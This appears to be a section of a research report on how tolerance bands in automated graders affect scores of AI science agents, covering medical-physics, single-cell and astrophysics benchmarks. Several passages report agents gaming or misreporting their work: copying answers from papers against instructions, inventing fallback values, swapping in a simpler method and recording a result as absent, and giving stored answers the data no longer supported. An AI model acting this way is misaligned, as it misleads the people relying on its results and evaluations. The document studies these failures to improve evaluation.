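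Ten of GPT-6 Luna's failing calibration answers had the values that would result from using the wrong reference temperature, 20 °C instead of 22 °C. When Nusrat checked the text of the responses, only three had used 20 °C, though all ten contained the other two mistakes. A number can therefore match a known mistake that the model didn't make, which limits how well anyone can diagnose an agent's errors from its answers alone.

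### What 15 percent would do to the same calculations

The bands in this benchmark are narrow, and a 15 percent band would hide far more. The clearest case is a correction for distance. In many treatments, the machine rotates around a point inside the patient that is 100 cm from the radiation source. In these problems, the hospital has calibrated the machine at a slightly greater distance: 100 cm plus the depth at which the dose peaks, d_max. Because the patient's target is closer to the source than the calibration point, it receives more radiation, by a factor of

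((100 + d_max) / 100)²

If d_max is 1.5 cm, the factor is 1.030. A physicist who leaves it out underestimates the dose the beam delivers and runs the machine for too long. In one published example, the correct setting is 307.7 monitor units (the machine's measure of beam output), but leaving out the factor gives 317.0.

Across the benchmark, the omission raises the setting by 3.0 to 6.5 percent. The tolerance for this calculation is 1 percent, so the grader rejected the mistake every time. A 15 percent band, which in the example would run from about 262 to 354 monitor units, would accept all of these wrong settings.

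Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out this correction in 19 of 20 problems and solved the other one. With a 15 percent band, the same answers would score 20 out of 20 instead of 1. In five of the 19 responses, the model claimed that treatments of this type need no such correction, which is true for machines calibrated at the rotation point but not for the one in the problem. Leaving out the correction in practice would give every patient treated this way 3 to 6.5 percent more radiation than prescribed.

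More obvious errors would also pass. In the calibration example above, the air temperature is 24.1 °C and the reference temperature is 22 °C. The correct temperature factor, calculated in kelvin, is 297.3 / 295.2, or 1.007. An agent that forgets to convert to kelvin would use 24.1 / 22, or 1.095, and its answer would be 8.8 percent too high.

Nusrat also planted 150 mistakes in calculations that models had to check. Twenty-two changed the result by less than 5 percent, 45 by 5 to 20 percent, and 83 by more than 20 percent. A 15 percent band would hide at least 22 and possibly as many as 67. The sample leaves out the smallest mistakes because Nusrat planted only those that fell outside the narrow bands.

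Discrepancies of this size also occur in hospitals. When clinics in the United States switched to TG-51, Tailor and colleagues compared the change that 151 institutions reported for 1,230 beams with the change they expected. About half of the reported changes differed from the expected value by more than 1 percent. The largest discrepancies were about 8 percent, so a 15 percent band would have flagged none of them. Some came from differences in equipment or set-up, and others from misread tables and wrongly chosen factors.

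*Accident prevention in radiotherapy* (Holmberg, 2007) describes a British hospital where staff did not know that their planning software already corrected for distance, and applied the correction again by hand. Patients received too little radiation for about nine years before anyone noticed. In an American case, a physicist estimated the strength of a radioactive source from a badly drawn graph, and patients received overdoses of 10 to 55 percent. The smallest of these overdoses would fall within a 15 percent tolerance band.

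### How far the experiment reaches

The 97-mistake experiment measures which mistakes a grader can detect, not how often models make them. A mistake the grader always misses may be one that no model makes, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always made the distance-correction mistake, which the grader always caught. The count of 146 out of 180 also depends on which mistakes Nusrat thought of. A list with more small corrections would have made the same grader look worse.

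The problems are protocol calculations, in which the prompt supplies the data and the protocol largely fixes the method. The models answered them without running code. A data-analysis agent has to choose which rows to drop, how to normalise and what model to fit, and there may be no single correct sequence of steps to define mistakes against. The relation between error size and band width still holds, since it is arithmetic. But the rejection rates do not carry over, because nobody has listed comparable mistakes for open-ended analysis and measured how far each one moves the answer.

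### Are near misses harmless?

One defence of wide bands is that small errors are usually harmless. *WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark on wireless networks, treats slightly inaccurate numbers as benign and treats wrong units and wrong orders of magnitude as serious errors, which a tolerance band still rejects. Nusrat's experiment partly supports this defence, because the grader rejected at least 95 percent of the wrong answers for every unit mistake except confusing minutes with decimal hours.

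Many small errors are also just imprecise arithmetic. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) examines how much of a long calculation a model completes before its first wrong step. For one model, that share was 51.7 percent when each step had to be within 0.1 percent of the correct value, and 85.1 percent when each step had to be within 1 percent.

But the size of an error is weak evidence of its cause. Omitting the distance correction reflects a misunderstanding of the physics, yet it can change the answer by as little as 3 percent. This mistake accounts for 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 38 failed answers across the benchmark, and a 15 percent band would have accepted all 19.

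How much a wide band hides depends on the errors agents make. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed mechanical parts, and halving every tolerance changed no verdict. The bad parts had gross faults, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place. But when agents produced each part in a single attempt, cutting the tolerances to a quarter of their original size raised the number of bad parts they presented as finished from 22 to 33 out of 156.

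*CausalVerify* (2026) tests how well models estimate the effect of one thing on another from data, and by default accepts estimates within 50 percent of the reference. Of the 426 analyses that ran successfully, 27.2 percent missed a 10 percent band and 15.5 percent missed the 50 percent band. About 50 estimates, or one in seven of those that passed, were between 10 and 50 percent off. Some of these may be sound analyses of noisy data, which can't be distinguished from mistakes by the numbers alone. Widening the band to 100 percent accepted only about six more estimates, but a band that wide includes zero, so an analysis that found almost no effect would pass.

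## Can an agent pass without doing the analysis?

An agent that never opens the data can still report a number inside the tolerance band. This is more likely when the band is wider or the agent already knows more about the answer.

### The odds of a lucky guess

Suppose an agent knows only that the answer lies between 100 and 1,000, and picks a number at random, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to land between 100 and 200 as between 400 and 800, because each range spans a factor of two. Only the ratio between the two ends of a range matters. A band with relative tolerance ε runs from r × (1 − ε) to r × (1 + ε), so the reference answer r cancels out:

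chance of a pass = log₁₀((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)) / D

D is the number of factors of ten that the guesses cover, which is 1 here. The formula assumes the whole band lies inside the range of the guesses. With ε = 0.15, the chance that a guess passes is log₁₀(1.353), or about 13 percent.

| Tolerance | Answer known to within a factor of 100 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
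| 5% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 15% | 6.6% | 13% | 44% |

Asking for several numbers makes a task much harder to pass by guessing. If a task has three fields and the agent must guess each one independently, a 13 percent chance of passing each field becomes a 0.2 percent chance of passing the task.

An agent that knows typical values can more easily pass without doing the analysis. Suppose the correct answers to one kind of question vary around a typical value with a standard deviation of 10 percent. An agent that always reports the typical value would pass about 87 percent of the time with a 15 percent tolerance band, and about 8 percent of the time with a 1 percent band.

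Most pass-or-fail graders also give zero for both blank and wrong answers, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. If a guess has a 13 percent chance of passing, a benchmark would have to subtract about 0.15 points for each wrong answer to cancel the expected gain.

### One answer for every problem

Nusrat measured how often a model could pass MedPhysBench problems by giving a typical value without doing the calculation. For each type of calculation and level of difficulty, he found the single answer that worked best on 500 problems, then tried it on 500 others. It passed on at most 8 percent of the new problems in every category except the hardest beam calibrations under the TG-51 protocol, where it passed on 29 percent.

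Those calibrations have the narrowest band in the benchmark, 0.5 percent. Random guesses spread over a factor of ten would fall within it 0.4 percent of the time. The constant passes 29 percent of the time because the correct answers, the dose a machine delivers per monitor unit, barely vary from problem to problem. If the answers follow a bell curve, that pass rate implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 percent. With a 15 percent band, the same constant would pass practically every time.

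On the 20 hardest calibrations in the test, four models each got between 5 and 13 right. A constant answer with a 29 percent pass rate would get at least 5 right in about 73 percent of such tests, so a score near the bottom of that range is weak evidence of a model's ability.

A simple rule also scores well on the benchmark's error-checking tasks without any calculation. It flags any result outside the middle 95 percent of correct results for that type of problem. Nusrat found that the rule caught 37 percent of the planted errors, mainly because most of them were large, and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct results.

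### Taking the evidence away

Scoring a constant answer shows how well a model could do without the data, but not whether a real agent used the data. Zhang and Li tested this by changing the data and checking whether the agent's answer changed too.

Zhang and Li started with BAISBench, which has 193 multiple-choice questions drawn from published single-cell studies. A single statistic computed from the supplied files could settle only 22 of these questions, and for four of those the files did not support the stored answer, which left 18. They added four simulated problems from GeneBench-Pro, whose grader uses tolerance bands.

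For each question they prepared altered copies of the data. In one, they shuffled the rows and renamed the identifiers, which left the evidence intact. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In a third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different answer. They recomputed the statistic that determined the answer on every copy to confirm that each edit had worked. The agents also answered the BAISBench questions with no data.

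In one question, agents must choose which of four genes identified the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a hamstring tendon. The stored answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. The agents chose it in all 16 runs when the data were intact, and in all 16 when the gene was missing from the files. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but picked it as "the only option left". When the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, the agents switched to PAX7 in only five runs.

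The table gives results for all 18 questions as percentages. Claude Code and Codex CLI are general coding agents, and each of their models answered every version three times. Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research, ran once.

| Agent and model | Score with data | Score without data | Score after withdrawal | Runs that followed the reversal | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
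| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 33 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 15 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 28 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 31 |
| Biomni, Sonnet 5 | 100 | not run | 72 | 67 | 28 |

The grader used the original answer key throughout, so a high score after withdrawal or reversal means the agent kept an answer the data no longer supported. On average, the three Claude Code models scored 95 percent with the data and 83 percent without the data. They kept 77 percent of the credit after withdrawal and gave the old answer in 30 percent of runs after a reversal.

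Zhang and Li combine these tests into a stricter measure, which they call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a correct answer only if it also changes that answer or reports the gap when the evidence is removed, and switches to the new answer when the evidence is reversed. By this measure, the Claude Code models fall from 95 to 41 percent. Sonnet 5, which answered every original question correctly, gets 31 percent, while the less accurate Haiku 4.5 gets 56. Part of Haiku's lead comes from changing its answer when evidence was removed, without reporting that anything was missing. Six agents are also too few to establish that the ranking reverses.

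### Did the agents fail to analyse the data, or not need to?

To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Without the data, the Claude Code models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With the data, it fell only from 94 to 91 percent. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. So the agents could analyse the data, but when they recognised the genes they often relied on what they already knew.

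Keeping the old answer is sometimes defensible. After one reversal, Sonnet 5 found that a gene specific to the eye's rod cells was most active in the cones, decided the column was probably mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. A human analyst might do the same. But most runs that kept the old answer didn't mention a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, which they did 67 percent of the time.

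The result was also partly due to the answer format, which required the agent to choose an answer. In 35 percent of the withdrawal runs, the agent reported that the data could not settle the question, but in 84 percent of those it still gave the stored answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude Code models chose it in 57 percent of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact. Credit for the stored answer after withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 percent.

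The benchmark score could not detect any of this. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, a run that followed the reversed data scored lower than one that ignored them, and model judges that read the agent's steps did no better under their usual instructions. BAISBench was not designed to grade altered data, so this is not a fault in its ordinary use, but it does mean that an agent could get full marks on the original questions without ever using the files.

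### What carries over to numbers

Multiple choice makes it easier to pass without the data, because an agent can rule out the other options. In several withdrawal runs with coded names, the agents checked the three genes still in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. A question that asks for a number has no options to rule out.

The four GeneBench-Pro problems fit this expectation. Their data are simulated, so a model has no published result to remember. The Claude Code models passed 7 of 36 runs on the original data and none after withdrawal. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only four problems and the models failed most runs even on the original data. The problems also reveal the opposite fault, which is that a model can do the analysis and still fail. In one problem, the model had to estimate how much the strength of a contact between two stretches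 of DNA differs between patients and controls. The correct difference was 2.40, and Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the correct answer became −2.40 and the model's estimate became −1.87. The model had followed the evidence exactly, but both estimates were 22 percent off and scored zero. A 15 percent band would have rejected them too.

In two of the four problems, Zhang and Li removed the signal by shuffling the genotypes or phenotypes between samples. The agents never reported that the signal was gone. They fitted a model as usual and reported an effect near zero, an answer that would pass any tolerance band that includes zero.

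### Guessing published results

ReplicationBench is a better test of recall, because its answers are numbers from published astrophysics papers that a model may have seen in training. Ye and colleagues removed those numbers from the copies of the papers they gave the agents. To measure what a model could still guess, they stopped it from running code and required a best guess for every task.

The table compares these guesses with the models' normal scores and with a single run in which the agents could see the answers in the papers. All figures are percentages.

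| Model | Normal score | Guessing without code | Answers visible in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 5.0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 | 8.1 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 1.8 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 | 8.3 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6.0 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 8.0 | 23 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern, though they warn that these rates are not a strict upper limit. The rates are low, but so are the scores with the data. By guessing, o3 and o4-mini score more than half as much as they do by working with the data, whereas GPT-5 scores a tenth as much. Half of o3's passes weren't necessarily guesses, since it may have computed answers it could have guessed. Still, a difference of a few points between two models could come from what they remember.

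The last column shows the scores when copying was possible. Claude Sonnet 3.7 more than doubled its score, often by copying values after several failed attempts, although the instructions forbade this. GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models did not score higher.

Human experts also read the agents' work and, in early runs, occasionally found invented answers, including "best-guess fallback" values, but Ye and colleagues give no count. Ten authors of the original papers then rated runs by three models for cheating, on a scale from 1 (blatant) to 4 (no sign of it), where 3 means minor concerns. The averages were 3.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.58 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 3.85 for o3. These averages could still include a few blatant cases. Each author also rated only the paper on which the agents had scored highest, where the agents may have had less reason to cheat.

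Workarounds were a more common complaint than invented numbers. Agents replaced the required method with a simpler one, or gave up early and blamed a lack of computing power. In one task on galaxies, Claude Sonnet 3.7 split the light from glowing gas into a narrow and a broad component, as required. In a later task, it wrote new code that fitted only one component and recorded the broad one as absent. The paper's author objected that this made it look as if the agent had searched for the broad component and found nothing.

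The final instructions told agents never to guess and to return an empty value if they could not compute a result. With these instructions in place and the answers hidden, Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing in the final runs.

### When the band becomes a training reward

Instructions can discourage guessing, but a model also learns from what its training rewards. In the reinforcement learning that Qiao and colleagues use, the agent attempts each question four times and each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

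Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the reference answer is 200 and the reward is 1 for any answer within 15 percent. If the four attempts give 172, 190, 200 and 228, all of them earn 1. No attempt earns more than the average, so the agent learns nothing about which was closest. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) devotes a chapter to this "advantage collapse." With a 1 percent band, only 200 would earn the reward. Its advantage would be 1.73, and the others would each get −0.58.

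If the attempts give 172, 200, 250 and 300, the first two pass and both get an advantage of 1. Training then reinforces the analysis that gave 172 exactly as much as the one that gave 200.

Training with a wide band can still reward a model for removing a bias if its answers vary enough. Suppose they average 10 percent too high, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the reference. About 69 percent of them pass a 15 percent band, and removing the bias would raise this to 87 percent. If the standard deviation is only 2 percent, more than 99 percent already pass, so removing the bias would improve the score very little. Data analysis is often closer to the second case, because code that leaves out a correction gives the same wrong number every time.

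The same reasoning applies, within a much narrower band, to the 3 percent rule that Qiao and colleagues use as a reward. When the agent's four attempts at a task all pass or all fail, they drop the group from reinforcement learning and train the agent only to imitate a stored solution. They also reduce the reward for long answers by up to half. Inside the band, the reward can therefore depend on an answer's length but not on its accuracy. An exact answer of more than 1,024 tokens (word fragments) gets half the reward of a short answer that is 3 percent off.

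It is unknown whether this made the agents less precise. Qiao and colleagues report no training runs with a different band width. They also graded the tests with the same model judge, so the scores would not show an improvement from 2 percent off to exact. Reinforcement learning also accounts for only a small part of the gain. Imitation alone raised the smaller agent's average score from 11 to 63 percent, and the combined method raised it to 68 percent.

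The closest observed effect comes from forecasting. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained models to predict the length of New York transit disruptions from the text of service alerts. A pass-or-fail reward made training unstable and worsened performance. A reward that gave partial credit for close predictions worked better, and raised the share of predictions within five minutes of the truth by 35 percent over the strongest alternative. Standard regression models still had a smaller average error.

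This supports graded rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having no incentive to improve inside the band. A pass-or-fail reward also gives a near miss and a wild one the same score, which may matter more when most predictions miss. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) gives this reason for using a chart-reading reward that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the relative error grows, slowly at first and then faster.

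Other experiments found little or no benefit from partial credit. *UltraLogic* (2026) trained models on reasoning problems, and in early tests, those given rewards graded from 0 to 1 often stopped improving before they reached the best solutions. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a small question-answering model averaged 48.0 percent with an exact-match reward and 48.2 percent with a reward based on word overlap.

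## When does strict grading fail correct work?

A narrow tolerance band lets through fewer mistakes and lucky guesses, but it can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. Competent analysts often get different numbers from the same data, and some reference answers are wrong or are only one of several correct answers.

### How far apart sound analyses can be

In *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 trained analysts 12 datasets, each with a research question from published work. One question is whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The analysts worked independently and recorded every decision, such as which variables to control for and how to compute them. An analyst who thinks a player's size affects the referee might calculate body mass index and control for it, while another might leave size out.

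The analysts then judged whether each other's decisions were justifiable. They agreed 80 percent of the time on which variables to use and 75 percent of the time on how to compute them. After a group discussion, Gu and colleagues kept 536 decisions as the ground truth, including alternative approaches to the same question. An agent gets credit for matching any of them. To recognise equivalent code, BLADE converts each program into a graph of steps and compares the columns it produces, so the order of independent steps doesn't matter.

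BLADE scores decisions, not final estimates, so it doesn't measure how much the estimates differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) does. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind one claim. Effects are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result, and 57 percent came within 0.2.

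That wider band is plus or minus 0.20, which is a small effect by a common rule of thumb. A grader that used it could accept "no effect" when the reference answer was a small effect, and would still fail 43 percent of the reanalyses. Some of those may contain mistakes, but distance from the usual answer is a poor way to find them. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) report on 174 teams that analysed data on blue tits and eucalyptus trees. Some teams found strong effects, some weak ones, and some the opposite of the average trend. Gould and colleagues found that analyses far from the average were no more likely to get poor peer reviews than those close to it.

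AI agents disagree in the same way. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents, running Claude Sonnet or Opus, the same New York Stock Exchange data and asked how several measures of trading had changed. For the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, the estimates centred on a fall of 6.21 percent a year, and the middle half spanned 0.43 percentage points. For the realized spread, which estimates what those traders earn, the estimates centred on a rise of 4.75 percent, and the middle half spanned 5.28 points. A tolerance band of 15 percent on either side of 4.75 would span 1.4 points.

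The choice between using the measure itself and using its logarithm explained 88 percent of the variation in the quoted spread. No single choice explained more than 14 percent of the variation in the realized spread. The hardest case to grade was a measure based on autocorrelation, which is how strongly a series is related to its own past values. Agents that used absolute values had a median estimate of +1.6 percent a year, while those that kept the signs had one of −0.6 percent. The literature supported all of the agents' choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found estimates on both sides of zero, even after an AI auditor had removed runs with clear methodological failures.

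A change of sign can matter little when both estimates are close to zero. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17 percent were significantly positive. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90 percent of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. If the reference answer were 0.02, a 15 percent band would run from 0.017 to 0.023 and fail an estimate of 0.01, although both effects are close to zero. An absolute tolerance of 0.06 would accept every estimate between −0.037 and 0.037.

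When competent analysts disagree, some of them may be wrong. *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (2019) reports a challenge in which researchers analysed the same synthetic dataset about students. Most of their estimates of the average treatment effect were very similar, but they disagreed about whether the effect depended on students' earlier achievement. Half of the analyses found essentially no support for this dependence, although the organisers had built it into the data.

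### When the question has several answers

Some disagreements with a reference answer arise because the question is ambiguous. BLADE's red-card question comes from an earlier study in which many teams analysed the same data and reached different results. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that sociologists later identified four interpretations of that study's research question and attributed the variation in results to the question's lack of clarity. An analyst can answer one interpretation correctly and still miss a reference answer based on another.

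Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, describes the same problem in a benchmark task on photosynthesis. An AI agent helping with the review tried other constants and equations in the reference solution. Some were defensible in plant physiology but failed the grader badly. Wu didn't want to put the constants in the prompt, because finding them was part of the scientific work. Wu instead named the family of models the agent had to reconstruct. An expert could then find the intended answer, and an agent that chose the wrong model or constants would still fail.

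### The shielding problems

Nusrat's medical-physics benchmark shows that trying to remove an ambiguity can introduce an error. In its hardest shielding problems, the physicist calculates one wall thickness for leakage from the machine and another for scatter from the patient. The calculations use half-value layers, the thickness that halves the radiation, and tenth-value layers, the thickness that reduces it to a tenth.

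NCRP Report 151, an American guideline for radiotherapy rooms, has a "two-source rule" for barriers that must block two kinds of radiation. If the thicknesses calculated for each kind differ by less than one tenth-value layer, the physicist adds one half-value layer to the larger. Without the extra layer, each kind of radiation might meet the safety limit alone while the two together exceeded it.

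The half-value layer is larger for leakage than for scatter, because leakage penetrates concrete more deeply. Before releasing the benchmark, Nusrat compared the benchmark's code with a second implementation and found that five prompts allowed more than one defensible method. One was the shielding prompt, which left part of the two-source rule unclear. Nusrat rewrote it to use the half-value layer of whichever radiation needed the thicker wall.

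After testing the models, Nusrat read the report and found that its examples use the half-value layer for leakage even when scatter needs the thicker wall. The two rules give answers that differ by more than the 1 percent tolerance in 2 of the 20 hardest shielding problems.

The prompt also left out the use factor, the share of the machine's weekly workload delivered with the beam pointing in a given range of directions. The reference answer sets it to 1 for scatter, as the report's formula does. But the report's own examples at a scattering angle of 30 degrees use 1/4, while the International Atomic Energy Agency's examples at that angle use 1. Using 1/4 reduces the concrete needed for scatter by log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, tenth-value layers. In 495 generated problems at 30 degrees, the smaller factor made the final wall 4.8 to 27.9 percent thinner. Four of the 20 test problems use that angle.

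Twelve answers from six models failed even though they followed the report on one of these points. The table shows how each model's score on all 600 calculation problems would change if the grader accepted those answers.

| Model | Used the report's two-source rule | Used 1/4 at 30 degrees | Original score | Regraded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 1 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
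| GPT-6 Luna | 1 | 2 | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 3 | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 1 | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 1 | 76.5% | 76.7% |

The nine answers that used 1/4 are defensible because the prompt did not specify the factor and the report contains both values. The three two-source answers are harder to defend because they followed the report but ignored the rule in the prompt. Whether they count as false fails depends on whether the task tests shielding practice or instruction following.

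Nusrat still counted six other answers that used 1/4 as errors. They applied it at 60 or 90 degrees, where none of the report's examples use it.

Regrading barely affected the comparison between models. The same 51 of the 66 possible pairs still differed significantly. It mattered more for the top four models, which failed only nine calculations between them. Four of those failures came from the two faults in the shielding problems. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes but the benchmark's faults remain, so a growing share of failures will be false.

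Nusrat kept the original scores and plans to correct the prompts in the next version so that they state the report's two-source rule and a use factor of 1.

### Mistakes in the reference solutions

An agent's failures can also expose mistakes by the scientists who wrote the reference solution. In the fly-behaviour pipeline, one stage converts the flies' tracks to a common coordinate system. Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents consistently failed on the same recordings. They inspected the data visually and found that the reference solution had flipped the coordinates. In another stage, the reference code handled flips in a fly's angle incorrectly, and some of the scientist's definitions were wrong despite several rounds of peer review.

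Sometimes the reference solution was sound but the grading was too strict. Agents kept failing on two features that describe a fly's movement relative to its body. The grader now tests whether the agent's values reconstruct the movement almost as well as the scientist's do, instead of requiring the values to match. In the final statistical stage, the scientist's code had excluded some of the flies' steps based on their timing relative to the light stimulation. The prompt didn't mention this filter and agents tended not to apply it, so the team removed it from the reference solution.

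*TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, reports similar cases. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed wrong until the experts who had supplied the problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The model's answer was right in every such case. After the corrections, it failed only one problem under realistic conditions.

A benchmark team that investigates only failed answers can't find a wrong reference answer that the agent happens to match. Checking the stored answers against the data, as Zhang and Li did for BAISBench, can find such errors. If the team reviews only one model's failures, the corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it.

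### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Even a fairly lenient grader can fail a correct answer because of how the agent writes it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection. The grader passed a text answer if the response contained the stored answer or a listed alternative. It passed a numerical answer if any number in the response was within the tolerance, after allowing for several differences of scale.

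The grader still failed correct answers in forms that Sánchez had not listed. It could reject "$8.4M" when the stored answer was "$8.4 million", or a company's stock-market ticker when the stored answer was its legal name. It also missed some equivalent dates. Adding the missing equivalents changed 46 verdicts on 10 questions, all from wrong to right. Accepting more forms, like widening a tolerance band, can only change verdicts in that direction, and each added form is another way for a wrong answer to pass.

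To check the verdicts, Sánchez reviewed a sample of 84 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. The sample included 34 answers that the grader had failed but an automated second grader had passed. Sánchez agreed with the second grader on 30 of these and found it too lenient on the other four. The review also confirmed all 25 sampled answers that the original grader had passed. A sample this small can't rule out false passes, because the upper end of a standard 95 percent interval for zero errors in 25 is

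1.96² / (25 + 1.96²) = 13 percent

The review recorded 94 decisions, including rulings on disputed questions and follow-up checks. Sánchez found two questions defective after comparing them with their source documents. On all 41 questions, models from four of the six companies clearly scored lower when they had to search the whole collection. Excluding the two defective questions reduced that to two companies.

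The stored answer to a third question included a detail the question never asked for. Only 12 of 36 attempts passed, all by models from three companies, which happened to include that detail. The other three companies' models scored zero. The grader therefore created a difference between companies that no tolerance band could have removed, because the fault was in what the answer had to contain.

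### Questions with one exact answer

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by asking only questions with a single correct answer. *AutoSciBench* instructs language models to write such questions, specify the answer's format and grade by exact match. One question supplies simulated DNA sequences from a tumour and the same patient's normal tissue. The agent must count how many of 45 repetitive stretches of DNA have become unstable in the tumour, so the answer is a whole number. Another question asks which of 30 protein fragments a particular immune molecule is most likely to display, according to a named version of a prediction program run with its default settings.

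After writing a question, the model tries to solve it three times. A judge then checks whether the question and data support a unique answer, and the model revises the question if they do not. To produce hard questions, the model also revises any question that at least one attempt solved, for up to ten rounds. This risks keeping questions with wrong reference answers, because every sound attempt at them will be marked wrong. The judge should catch such questions, but it is the same model that wrote them.

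Results from newer models suggest that at least one set of questions has mostly sound reference answers. GPT-6 Astra matched 94 percent of the reference answers to questions written by GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over three fields. On the questions written by Claude Opus 4.8, the best average was 82 percent. It isn't clear from the scores how many of the remaining questions are hard and how many have wrong reference answers.

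Some questions are also less clear than intended. Two model judges rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it had an unambiguous, checkable answer. In computational biology, the questions by Opus 4.8 averaged 3.1 and those by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.1, compared with 2.4 for an existing human-written benchmark. In materials science, the human-written benchmark scored 4.8, well above both generated sets.

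Exact answers also limit what a benchmark can test. Naming the program and its version removes a source of disagreement, but then the agent no longer has to choose a method. Exact grading doesn't suit open-ended questions or estimates that depend on defensible choices. *AutoSciBench* leaves an existing clinical-imaging benchmark out of its accuracy comparison because that benchmark needs a model judge. Exact grading can also pass incorrect work. If an agent wrongly counts one stable stretch of DNA as unstable and misses another that is unstable, its total is still correct.

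### What a wider band cannot fix

Widening the band is reasonable when sound analyses of a clear question give slightly different numbers, but it is a poor remedy for an ambiguous question. To accept every wall calculated with a use factor of 1/4, the shielding grader would need a tolerance of about 28 percent, and it would then also accept walls that were 28 percent too thin because of a mistake. In the stock-market example, a grader with a reference answer of +1.6 would need a tolerance of about 138 percent to accept −0.6. It would then accept anything from −0.6 to 3.8, so an agent could pass by reporting no change. Stating in the question which use factor to apply, or whether to keep the signs, would remove the ambiguity and allow a narrow band.

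Widening the band around a wrong reference answer can let correct work pass, but it can also accept large errors while rejecting smaller ones. Suppose the true value is 100 but the stored answer is 110. A 5 percent band runs from 104.5 to 115.5, so a perfect analysis fails. A 15 percent band runs from 93.5 to 126.5, so the perfect analysis passes. But an answer of 126 also passes, while an answer of 93 fails even though it is much closer to the true value. If the stored answer were corrected to 100, a 5 percent band would pass the perfect analysis and fail the other two.

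## How much do scores and rankings change with the band?

Widening a tolerance band raises an agent's score or leaves it unchanged. How much the score rises and whether the ranking changes depend on how often the grader fails sound analyses and how often it passes flawed ones.

### From sound analyses to a score

Let p be the share of an agent's answers that come from a sound analysis. Let r be the false-fail rate, which is the share of sound answers that the grader rejects, and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of flawed answers that it accepts. Sound answers that pass make up p(1 − r) of the total, and flawed answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The observed pass rate s is their sum:

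s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 60 of them sound, and the grader fails 10 percent of sound answers (r = 0.10) and passes 20 percent of flawed ones (f = 0.20). It passes 54 sound answers and 8 flawed ones, so the agent scores 62 percent. That is close to the true 60 percent only because the 6 false fails almost cancel the 8 false passes. The same grader scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. An agent that is right 20 percent of the time scores 34 percent, and one that is right 95 percent of the time scores 86.5 percent.

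Solving the equation for p gives the true rate from the observed one:

p = (s − f) / (1 − r − f)

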